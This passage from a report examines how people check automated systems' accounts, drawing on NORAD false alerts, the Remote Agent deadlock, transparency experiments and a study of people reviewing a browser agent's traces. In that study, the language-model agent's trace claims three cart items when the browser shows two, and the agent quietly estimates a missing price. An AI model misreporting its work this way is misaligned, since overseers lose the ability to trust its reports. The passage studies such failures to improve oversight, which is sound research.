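The system's design made the sensor evidence the strongest. Infrared satellites could detect the heat of rocket motors and radars could track the missiles themselves, so the two depended on different physical effects. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as to NORAD's computers. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's processed warning with data that had never passed through the faulty equipment. Brown added that the same boards displayed both, so the missing sensor indications made the duty officers suspect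 a false alarm from the beginning.

The other two reasons required no second instrument. An attack would not have landed without anyone noticing, and two screens fed from the same source should not show different numbers of missiles. Such checks work well against random errors but are much weaker against a false account that is internally consistent, like the one NORAD had produced seven months earlier.

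On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning computers and produced signs of a mass attack. The General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, describes the data as a simulation that somebody had fed in inadvertently. Simulated attacks are meant to look real, so the data's internal logic would not have exposed the mistake. Comparing displays between command posts would not have exposed it either, since the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, records that the attack appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, although he was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation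 after six minutes, when satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles.

Telephoning NORAD was a good check in June 1980 because the fault lay in the equipment that composed the outgoing messages. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false attack, so its staff could contradict what SAC saw. The same call would not have been a good check in November 1979, when the false data entered upstream of both NORAD's and SAC's screens. The direct sensor data were independent of the fault in both events.

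### Finding and reproducing the NORAD fault

NORAD's clean screen helped its staff decide whether an attack was under way, but it did not help them find the fault because they could not see what their equipment was sending to the other command posts. To find the source, they ran the system again in the configuration of 3 June. The false warnings reappeared at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and because this was the live system, SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown reported that NORAD had changed its software after the first alert to catch a repeat of the error, but that the change did not immediately identify it.

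The investigators traced the error to an integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, the device that put NORAD's results into message form, though how firmly they established this is unclear. Hart and Goldwater write that the test of 6 June reproduced the mistake, and they list an engineering analysis that named the chip as the cause. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again under tests, according to documents in the National Security Archive collection. Both statements can be true if the whole system repeated the fault once and the chip never did so when tested on its own. In that case the engineers had good evidence that the fault lay somewhere in that configuration and weaker evidence about which component caused it. NORAD's commander conceded that nobody could replicate the precise failure behind the November 1979 alert.

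Some of NORAD's remedies did not depend on identifying the faulty chip correctly. NORAD replaced the imitation warnings with ordinary test messages, added checks that each outgoing message matched its source, and installed a display of the messages it was sending. SAC had ordered its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. It changed the order so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

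Hart and Goldwater were satisfied that the people in the system had judged the data correctly, and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. The senators did worry about an air of confusion they noticed after everyone had agreed that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began during it. Once operators have decided that a channel is producing false data, a true warning on that channel will look false too.

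### An AI controller that stopped giving commands

In May 1999 NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent fly Deep Space 1, an experimental spacecraft. Remote Agent had no language model. One component made plans, a second diagnosed spacecraft faults, and a third, the Executive, issued commands to carry out the plans. At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May, the ground team received a data packet confirming that Remote Agent was in control.

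Remote Agent had achieved 70% of the experiment's objectives by 7:00 the next morning, when the team noticed that a command was missing. SpaceDaily reported at the time that the software should have ordered the ion engine to shut down but had not. Parts of the software were still running, and it appeared active from the ground. As in Ohio, the clue was something that had not happened, but here the controllers knew what the plan required and when, so they could recognise the missing command as a fault.

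The team also had time, because the spacecraft was healthy and a single command from the ground could disable Remote Agent completely. They left it running for about nine hours while they used the Executive's low-level commands to collect diagnostic data, then halted it at 4:10 p.m. By late that afternoon they had found the error in the code.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains what had gone wrong. The software ran several tasks at once, and two of them depended on signals from each other. Before going to sleep, one task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived while it was busy. If the counter had not changed, the task slept until the next signal. The programmers had left a gap between this check and going to sleep, and in flight a signal arrived in that gap. The task had already found the counter unchanged,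 so it went to sleep and missed the signal. The other task was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping task could send, so neither could continue, a condition programmers call a deadlock.

The error depended on very unlikely timing and had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. A member of the team told the journalist McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Because the tests had never produced the timing that triggered the error, they gave little evidence that the program was free of it.

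Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center then tried to find the bug independently. The Remote Agent team, which had already found it, gave them the Executive's source code on the Friday without saying where the error was. Some of the group read the code and picked out about 700 questionable lines. The others, who were not told which lines their colleagues suspected, built a simplified version in Java and ran it through a model checker. A model checker works through every possible order in which the tasks could take their steps, including orders that testing would almost never produce. By Sunday morning the model checker had found a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight.

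The two investigations supported each other because the spacecraft data came from the actual failure, while the model checker showed, step by step, how the code could produce such a failure. Flight data alone could not have shown that. They were not fully independent, though. The group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes. Members on both sides of the exercise also recognised a pattern they had found in 1997, when they used a model checker on another part of the same software. That study found five errors, one of them essentially identical to this one. The programmers wrote the faulty code after that study ended.

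JPL's press release, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, praised the software's ability to diagnose its own problems and called it unexpectedly handy when the engine failed to turn off. But in Havelund and colleagues' account, people diagnosed the deadlock and wrote a patch. The mission decided not to send the patch because nobody had tested it enough and the fault was unlikely to recur. Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on the Friday.

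Of the five cases, this is the closest to an AI agent at 03:12, but much of the method would not transfer. People could read the Executive's instructions, and a model checker could search them once someone had simplified them. Engineers could examine the ordinary software around a language model in the same way, including the code that carries out its tool calls. The model itself has no equivalent of the 700 lines that engineers could search for the decision to stop pump B.

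### The cases by kind of claim

| Case | What the operators were led to believe | Kind of claim | What was true | Evidence by another path | When it led to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The relief valve had closed | State | It was stuck open | Drain-pipe heat, filling sump, falling pressure | Over two hours later |
| Salem | The shutdown had worked normally | Action | The automatic command had failed | Computer data on the order of events | Three days later |
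| 2003 blackout | The grid had no new faults | State, inferred from silence | Lines were failing | Telephone calls | Too late to prevent the blackout |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Missiles were on their way | Observation | The sensors had detected none | Direct sensor data | Within minutes |
| Remote Agent | The software was still working | State, inferred from activity | The Executive had deadlocked | The engine kept firing | Once an expected command was missing |

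Operators at both nuclear plants misjudged the connection between a command and its result. The operators at Three Mile Island knew about the command and assumed its result. At Salem, where they knew the result, they assumed that the automatic command had been able to produce it.

The missile-warning officers who reached the right conclusion fastest had the contrary evidence on the same board as the warning. The operators at Three Mile Island had to assemble it from several instruments, and those in Ohio from several conversations. This fits the idea that people act sooner on evidence they don't have to gather, but five cases are too few to establish it. The officers may also have been faster because they did this work every day and were checking a claim so extreme that anyone would have wanted a second source.

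None of the five systems gave a reason for its actions. The operators had to interpret lights, numbers, computer records and silence, and any explanations came from engineers afterwards. These cases therefore offer no example of a system giving a false reason.

### How often accounts are wrong

Accident reports cannot show how often a system's account is false, because investigators study the cases in which something went wrong and not the far more numerous cases in which the indicator light came on and the valve had in fact closed.

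NORAD came closest to having a rate of false reports, because it counted its conferences. Hart and Goldwater report that in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats. Four events led to a more serious threat assessment conference. Two involved false data inside the computers, and the other two involved real objects, a falling rocket body and Soviet missiles on a training launch. But before June 1980 nobody recorded how often the computers or communications equipment sent out false information. NORAD's spokesmen thought it might be two or three times a year.

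Smaller failures can easily go unrecorded. On 28 May 1980 the NORAD fault put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen for six seconds, and the public did not learn of it until Brown's memorandum was declassified decades later. The breaker failure of 22 February 1983 might have gone unnoticed if the breakers had worked on the 25th. Collections of famous accidents therefore probably include too few cases in which a wrong account had no consequences, though the size of the shortfall is unknown.

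Hindsight distorts the cases that do get reported. An investigator who knows that the valve was open can list the four readings that indicated it and leave out everything else the operators had to attend to. Computer data "showed" the first Salem failure in the sense that someone who knew what to look for could find it there, but that doesn't establish how likely a competent person was to find it without knowing.

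Investigators also choose where to stop when they trace a cause. The Pentagon's explanation of the June 1980 alerts centred on a 46-cent chip. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thought that blaming chips and individuals let officials avoid addressing faults in how they had designed and run the system. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by the grid's reliability council, NERC, excludes "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and assigns the causes to the decisions of people and organisations. The choice affects what gets repaired. A new chip would have stopped the random twos, but NORAD would have gone on testing its lines with messages that one wrong digit could turn into an attack warning.

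## Experiments on how well people check an automated system

Each accident happened only once, so investigators cannot tell how the same operators would have done with a different display. Experimenters can come closer to finding out because they know which accounts are false, can show the same false account to many people, and can change the display while keeping the task the same.

These experiments usually measure some mix of four outcomes. Understanding, which researchers often call situation awareness, is whether a person knows what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Workload is how demanding the task was. Error detection is how often a person rejects an account or advice that is wrong. Only error detection directly measures whether the supervisor at 03:12 would catch a false message, and a display can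 improve any of the other three without improving error detection.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Automation transparency is design that shows the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested it with licensed operating crews in full-scope nuclear simulators, which imitate the whole plant rather than a single task.

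Two of the experiments let crews see the automation that works on individual parts of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) define five types of this automation in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation on related studies. The types are ordinary controllers; interlocks, which block unsafe actions; limitations, which keep values within their operating range; protections, which keep values within safety limits; and automatic programs, which switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order. Crews performed better when they could see this automation at work, and Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that the results "appear to validate" the benefits of transparency at this level.

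In the third experiment, software took over the plant and carried out the operating procedures, and the crew could follow its work on dedicated displays. The benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise developers to be cautious about assuming that transparency will help with automation that behaves like an agent.

A conventional program that swaps feedwater pumps belongs with the component-level automation. A language-model agent that runs the feedwater system by following procedures is more like the software in the third experiment, although that software had no language model. The favourable evidence from professionals therefore applies to the simpler kind of supervisory system, while the unfavourable evidence applies to the kind that is harder to check.

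It is unclear why the benefit disappeared, because the third experiment changed both the automation and the way the crew saw it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, write that a 2009 experiment at the Halden simulator laboratory in Norway showed that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. That appears to be the third experiment. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's presentation, the automation in 2009 took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and crews stepped in when systems failed. The crews had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, so any single effect is harder to isolate.

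Jamieson and Skraaning later searched the 2009 data for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but did not find the drop in performance that theory predicted. The displays may have failed to help partly because crews who have kept track of the plant have less to gain from a better view of the automation.

### The three levels of the SAT model

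Designers have often used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to decide what to show operators. Jessie Chen and colleagues published it in 2014 for military staff who work with software agents. A Level 1 display shows the agent's goals and intentions, Level 2 adds the reasoning behind them, and Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen.

The levels roughly match Wiener's three questions, and the 03:12 message reaches Level 2. To reach Level 3, it would have to add something like "I expect pressure at pump C to hold, and will stop pump C if it falls below the same limit."

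*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports one of the main experiments on the model. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which recommended a best plan and a second choice for each mission. Every participant worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. People used the agent's advice more accurately when they saw more of its reasoning, and their decision time and workload did not increase.

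Skraaning and colleagues reviewed this experiment and the others that tested the model, and found the evidence unconvincing. Task performance sometimes rose with each added level and sometimes did not. Workload mostly showed no significant change. Trust rose clearly in some data, but in the unmanned-vehicle experiment it rose only in particular blocks of missions. Several of the papers reported no measurements of situation awareness, although the model is named after it. One that did measure it found no effect, and another found improvements that the reviewers call small. The effect sizes they print for those improvements, 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale that stops at 1, would be very large, so they probably meant 0.06 to 0.07.

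The reviewers' more basic complaint was that designers had put the same kind of information at Level 1 in one experiment and at another level elsewhere, and were sometimes inconsistent within a single design. If two experiments use the same label for different displays, their results neither support nor contradict each other. The reviewers also wanted a control condition to compare the levels against. They concluded that the technical basis for this kind of transparency was too weak to guide design, and that nuclear developers should test each display on people in realistic conditions.

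### Reviews and experiments since the criticism

Later work is more favourable to transparency in general, though not to the model's three steps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments, found an overall trend towards a benefit. The effects on understanding, workload and performance varied with the task, the type of agent, and how closely designers had integrated the extra information into the displays people already used for the task. The effect of integration is consistent with the nuclear results, in which separate agent displays did not help.

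*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment with 131 undergraduates. They had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a display roughly at Level 1 and 100 with one that covered all three levels. With the fuller display, they used the aid more accurately, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the aid more.

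This answers part of the criticism, because several experiments with similar vehicle tasks have now produced results in the same direction. But the students went from Level 1 to all three levels in one step, so the result does not show whether the reasoning or the predictions helped them. It also does not support the idea that each level adds something to the one below.

Atkinson, Stensrud and McSorley tested 45 people with simulated crew members meant for training naval aircrew. The level of transparency changed participants' workload but not their performance or situation awareness. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much information to see made them no more accurate than giving them a fixed display.

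*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, provides some of the best recent evidence from professionals. The researchers asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload, though the researchers add a caveat about how long it took to understand the display. The navigators' task was to interpret the display correctly, which is different from noticing that it is wrong.

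The wider maritime literature does not settle that question. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. They report that shore-based operators are most likely to act unsafely during handovers and emergencies. They propose a design for displays that adjust how much they explain to suit the operator's mental state, and call for realistic simulators to train the operators who would use them.

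### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, for instance by following its advice when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. A display that makes people more accurate overall can make this bias worse.

Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time. With a plain display, people accept 80% of its correct advice and reject 60% of its wrong advice, so they decide correctly in 75% of cases. With a fuller display, they accept 95% of the correct advice but reject only 50% of the wrong advice. They now decide correctly in about 84% of cases, but they catch fewer of the aid's errors.

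Researchers often use a measure called sensitivity, which is meant to separate a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general willingness to say yes:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. In the invented example, d′ rises from about 1.1 to 1.6, so even this measure improves while error detection gets worse. A supervisor deciding whether to install the fuller display would need the two acceptance rates reported separately.

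Real experiments show a similar pattern. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier studies by Tatasciore and colleagues in which transparency raised sensitivity, mostly by leading people to accept more correct advice. It also made them more willing to agree with the aid in general. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice, and their sensitivity fell. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told participants in a simulated ship-steering task which features of the situation an imperfect aid took into account. The participants followed the aid more and did better at the task. That is a good outcome when the aid is usually right, but it does not show that they became better at spotting its mistakes.

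A system could also show the operator when its confidence is low. In the 2024 experiment with undergraduates, about half the students saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct, and overall they did no better than students without this information. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of how pilots respond to ice on the aircraft, pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even when it was right.

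### Explanations and the cost of checking them

Explanations from AI systems can have the same effect as fuller displays. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI recommendations on three sets of problems. In two sets, people judged whether a review was positive or negative, and in the third they answered questions from a law-school admission test. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

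Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. If checking is nearly as hard as doing the task, going along with the AI takes less effort, and a person may choose to do so deliberately. This account differs from the natural interpretation that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine its content.

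In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance, meaning accepting the AI's answer when it was wrong, if the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check. They helped less when they were hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that it is not a fixed weakness of human thinking.

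This supports Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful when they make an answer easy to verify. The supervisor can judge the 03:12 message by whether it makes its claims easier to check. Its sentence about suction pressure is easy to read but does not help the supervisor check the pressure. A link to the separate gauge's record at 03:12 would make that easier. A maze route is unusually easy to check, however, because everything needed is on the page, whereas the supervisor's screen in a plant may show only what the suspect system supplied.

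### Checking the trace of an AI agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the supervisor's problem with an AI system. In three studies, people checked the work of Magentic-UI, a language-model agent that operates a web browser for a user. The agent leaves a trace, a step-by-step record containing descriptions of its actions, its reasons for them, summaries and screenshots. The trace therefore mixes the agent's own account with evidence of what was on the screen. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

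In one study, participants set the agent several tasks at once and then reviewed the results. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of annual and daily tickets to an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this entry, but the cart shown in the browser on the next panel held two.

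In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. People often checked only the final answer, or looked at the trace only if the answer seemed odd. Several complained that the trace was too long and repetitive to go back through.

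Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's sequence of actions. A cited summary linked statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart (39%), 12 of 23 with the cited summary (52%) and 15 of 23 with the specification (65%). Each format came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes a task compared with about six and a half for the other formats.

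Participants' reasons help explain why the flowchart did so badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price at one step, and a diagram of the plan doesn't show that error. Similarly, "pressure fell, so I stopped the pump and started the spare" describes a sensible procedure, but that isn't evidence that the pressure fell.

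For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It listed requirements and assumptions, linked each one to highlighted passages and screenshots in the full trace, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Two answers in each set were right and two were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

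Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages also allow the results to be broken down further:

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
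| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people using the original trace had rejected.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, and a manager could have used that doubt as a signal to look again. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases.

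These samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express each effect in standard deviations. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which is compatible with a useful improvement or a moderate loss. Confidence among people who accepted wrong answers rose by 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, the only published interval that excludes zero, and only barely. The evidence that people caught errors faster is no stronger than the evidence for this rise in confidence.

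The marks probably contributed to the false confidence because the researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own reasoning. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick that looked like the result of a separate check. In the terms used for instruments, the trace and the ticks had a common cause of failure. The new interface made the agent's account easier to read and navigate, but its truth was about as hard to check as before. That may be why the interface did not reduce overreliance in the way that easy explanations did in the maze. Many participants also redid tasks in their own browsers, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have evened out performance between the two interfaces.

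In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants used the paper's interface to answer questions about what an agent had done. They took 90 seconds per question on average, compared with 145 for an ordinary interface, and got 93% right instead of 80%. This shows better understanding of the trace but not necessarily better checking, because participants had to find key information in the trace. Someone could answer every question correctly even if the agent had misreported what it had put in the cart.

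The counts in the table can also be used to estimate how much a second opinion should reduce suspicion. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent's account is wrong and asks a colleague to read its trace. If the colleague performs like the participants with the new interface, who accepted all the right answers and 11 of the 24 wrong ones, the colleague's approval lowers that chance to about 10%. In the earlier example, a low reading from the separate gauge reduced a similar suspicion to below 1%. The 10% is only a rough indication because the colleague's error rate comes from office workers who checked web searches, but an instrument with its own sensor would have to be very poor to reduce suspicion so little.

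### From frequent planted errors to a rare one

Half of the answers in the trace experiment were wrong, and so was a quarter of the advice in the experiment with undergraduates. Researchers plant errors this often because rarer errors would make the experiments too long. If one account in 1,000 were false and each took four minutes to check, a participant would need an average of about 67 hours to encounter one false account.

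How often accounts are false affects how people check them. Suppose a supervisor challenges half of all false accounts and 5% of true ones. If a quarter of the accounts are false, about 77% of the challenges are justified. If only one in 1,000 is false, about 1% are justified, and nearly every challenge wastes time. Most people would then start to challenge less. More reliable AI agents would worsen this problem by making false accounts rarer.

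In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, summarised in the 2024 paper on undergraduates, a more transparent display helped people reject an aid's bad advice when the aid was often wrong, but not when it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues think that people using the reliable aid may not have looked at the extra information closely enough to use it. A display that helps in an experiment with frequent errors may therefore not help in a control room where the system has been right for months.

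Participants in these experiments also know that their job is to judge the system's output. People in ordinary work seem to check less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with seventeen software developers, who described their oversight of AI agents as spot checks and rules of thumb. It also summarises a study of four engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. A one-hour experimental session cannot easily reproduce the loss of attention over a 12-hour shift.

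Students may also represent operators poorly, though this does not always make the results too optimistic. Laboratory research had suggested that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critic, note that only four of the 18 studies in the main meta-analysis behind this claim included any non-students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the claim with licensed nuclear crews and realistic procedures because the evidence for it in complex work seemed weak. According to the 2018 presentation, two of their procedure-automation experiments did not match the predicted pattern. However, most participants in one of these were engineers who worked alone, so it provides little evidence about crews.

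Nobody can tell from the existing experiments what share of false accounts a real control-room crew would catch. An experienced operator might catch more than students choosing between imaginary vehicles, because the operator knows which readings should move together and roughly how fast pressure can fall, and has colleagues who may notice what one person misses. But the operator might also catch fewer, because operators have much more to do than judge one sentence.

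Disappointing results from these experiments probably apply to control rooms better than encouraging ones. In the trace experiment, people were looking for errors, errors were common, and an independent source was one browser tab away, yet they still missed 11 of 24. If a display doesn't improve detection under those conditions, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a control room at 03:12. Success is harder to generalize, because a display that helps when errors are common might still fail when false accounts are rare. There is even less evidence on how well people check a system's reasons, because these experiments mostly measure whether people accept a wrong answer, not how often they would notice a false reason for a correct action.

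Skraaning (2024) outlines experiments closer to what the supervisor needs. Individual operators at a simulator would face automation that masks a fault in the plant, works against another automatic system, or does not detect its own limits. Researchers could imitate a rare event by running such a simulator normally for hours and giving each crew a single false account. Each crew would provide only one observation, because its members would be suspicious afterwards. If 20 crews took part and 11 caught the false account, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

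## How working control rooms check automation and what rules require

Operators learn where an automated system goes wrong by using it every day, and after a serious event they follow written procedures to find out what happened. Nearly all of this experience comes from conventional automation. Control rooms now use some AI, but most of it cannot move a valve or open a breaker.

### AI in control rooms in late 2026

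Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 American reactors had the chance to bring AI into their operations this year, and that most accepted. In August, the Californian company Atomic Canyon announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to plants across North America (Atomic Canyon, 2026). NIVA does less than the word "operations" suggests, as it answers questions from a library of technical documents and finds reports of similar past events. The library includes NRC guides, industry standards and research reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A troubleshooting module is still in development.

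NIVA's answers cite the records behind them, so an engineer can compare an answer with its source. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of easy verification, but it works only if someone opens the record, and a document about pumps in general cannot show what happened to pump B at 03:12. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to an NRC symposium, Austin (2026) warned that all the screenshots in his slides represented "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT".

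In 2025, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California was using Atomic Canyon's document search. The company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), "No way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". Neither he nor the plant's owner ruled out a larger role for AI later.

A tool called Equipment AI comes closer to addressing the supervisor's problem. Its maker, Nuclearn (2026), says it combines sensor data, operator logs, maintenance history and procedures to help staff diagnose alarms. The company claims that several nuclear plants use it and respond to alarms much faster, but gives no figures. At 03:12 such a tool might quickly find that a technician had replaced the suction pressure sensor the day before, which would be very useful. But if it read that same sensor, its agreement with the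 system's message would be little evidence that the message was correct.

Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have tried giving a language model the narrower job of explaining the findings of a diagnostic program called PRO-AID. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that these findings included a faulty sensor at a test facility. Because PRO-AID makes the diagnosis and the language model only explains it, the explanation could be wrong when the diagnosis is right, so an operator would need to see both.

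Power-grid centres are also testing advisory tools. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would pilot Genie, a generative AI program from the software company OATI, to analyse outage reports that its staff had been reading themselves.

In the clearest recent example of AI acting on a reactor, engineers in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana (Idaho National Laboratory, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). They first used an ordinary digital control loop to calculate how far to move an auxiliary control rod. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good results. The reactor's own safety systems could override these controls throughout. The experiment showed that such a controller can hold a real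 reactor's power steady, but it did not test whether an operator could check the controller's account of a mistake.

Remote monitoring, a long-term aim of the work at Purdue, would make that check harder because operators could not walk to a pump to see whether it was turning. In Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, the reactor's associate director, Stylianos Chatzidakis, imagines staff monitoring several reactors from hundreds or thousands of miles away.

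| System | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIVA | Searches documents and past event reports | In service |
| Equipment AI | Helps diagnose alarms | In service at several plants, according to its maker |
| Genie | Analyses grid outage reports | Pilot announced in 2025 |
| PRO-AID with a language model | Explains equipment faults | Tested at a test facility |
| PUR-1 controller | Adjusts a research reactor's power | Demonstrated in July 2026 |
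| PROMETHEUS | Would run a reactor autonomously | Planned |

PROMETHEUS is a joint project between Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA, as POWER reported in February in *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

Research on AI advice in control rooms has mostly neglected whether operators can check that advice. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, analysed 25 recent studies in depth. Twenty dealt with situation awareness, 12 with trust and seven with explainability. Researchers usually measured trust by asking people to rate it, and few connected it to whether people could verify what the system told them. A high rating in such a study does not show whether the crew had good reason to trust the system.

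### How air traffic controllers learn what to trust

Field studies of air traffic control give a better picture of how trust develops at work. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also interviewed 12 controllers and some instructors, and the interviews averaged an hour.

The controllers use software that warns them when it predicts that aircraft will come too close together. One said that when an aircraft needed to climb, at least half of the conflicts the tool predicted "were never conflicts", and that a controller had to become good at weeding them out. Another thought that 90% of a tool's output was "spot on" but recognised situations in which its output had been wrong before.

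Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern "trust contours". A controller trusts a tool more in some situations than in others, and learns from experience which situations those are. Controllers on the same watch, the group that works shifts together, swap advice about the tools, and different watches use the same equipment in different ways. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool need not be perfectly reliable, provided controllers can recognise when it isn't.

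This is what Lee and See mean by specific trust, and it seems to work well for conflict warnings. Controllers see many of them and often have enough information on the radar screen to judge whether a warning makes sense. But the study did not measure how often controllers dismissed real conflicts, so we can't tell whether a controller who ignores half of a tool's warnings is good at recognizing false alarms or has been lucky so far.

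A plant operator would learn much more slowly about messages like the one at 03:12. If the system changed pumps once a week and gave a false account of one change in 200, an operator who was always on duty would see a false account about every four years, and would learn from it only if somebody checked it. A software update could also change the situations in which the system errs, leaving the crew's knowledge out of date.

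### Judging two air traffic agents

The same research programme, Project Bluebird, is developing agents that could propose instructions to aircraft. It is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic.

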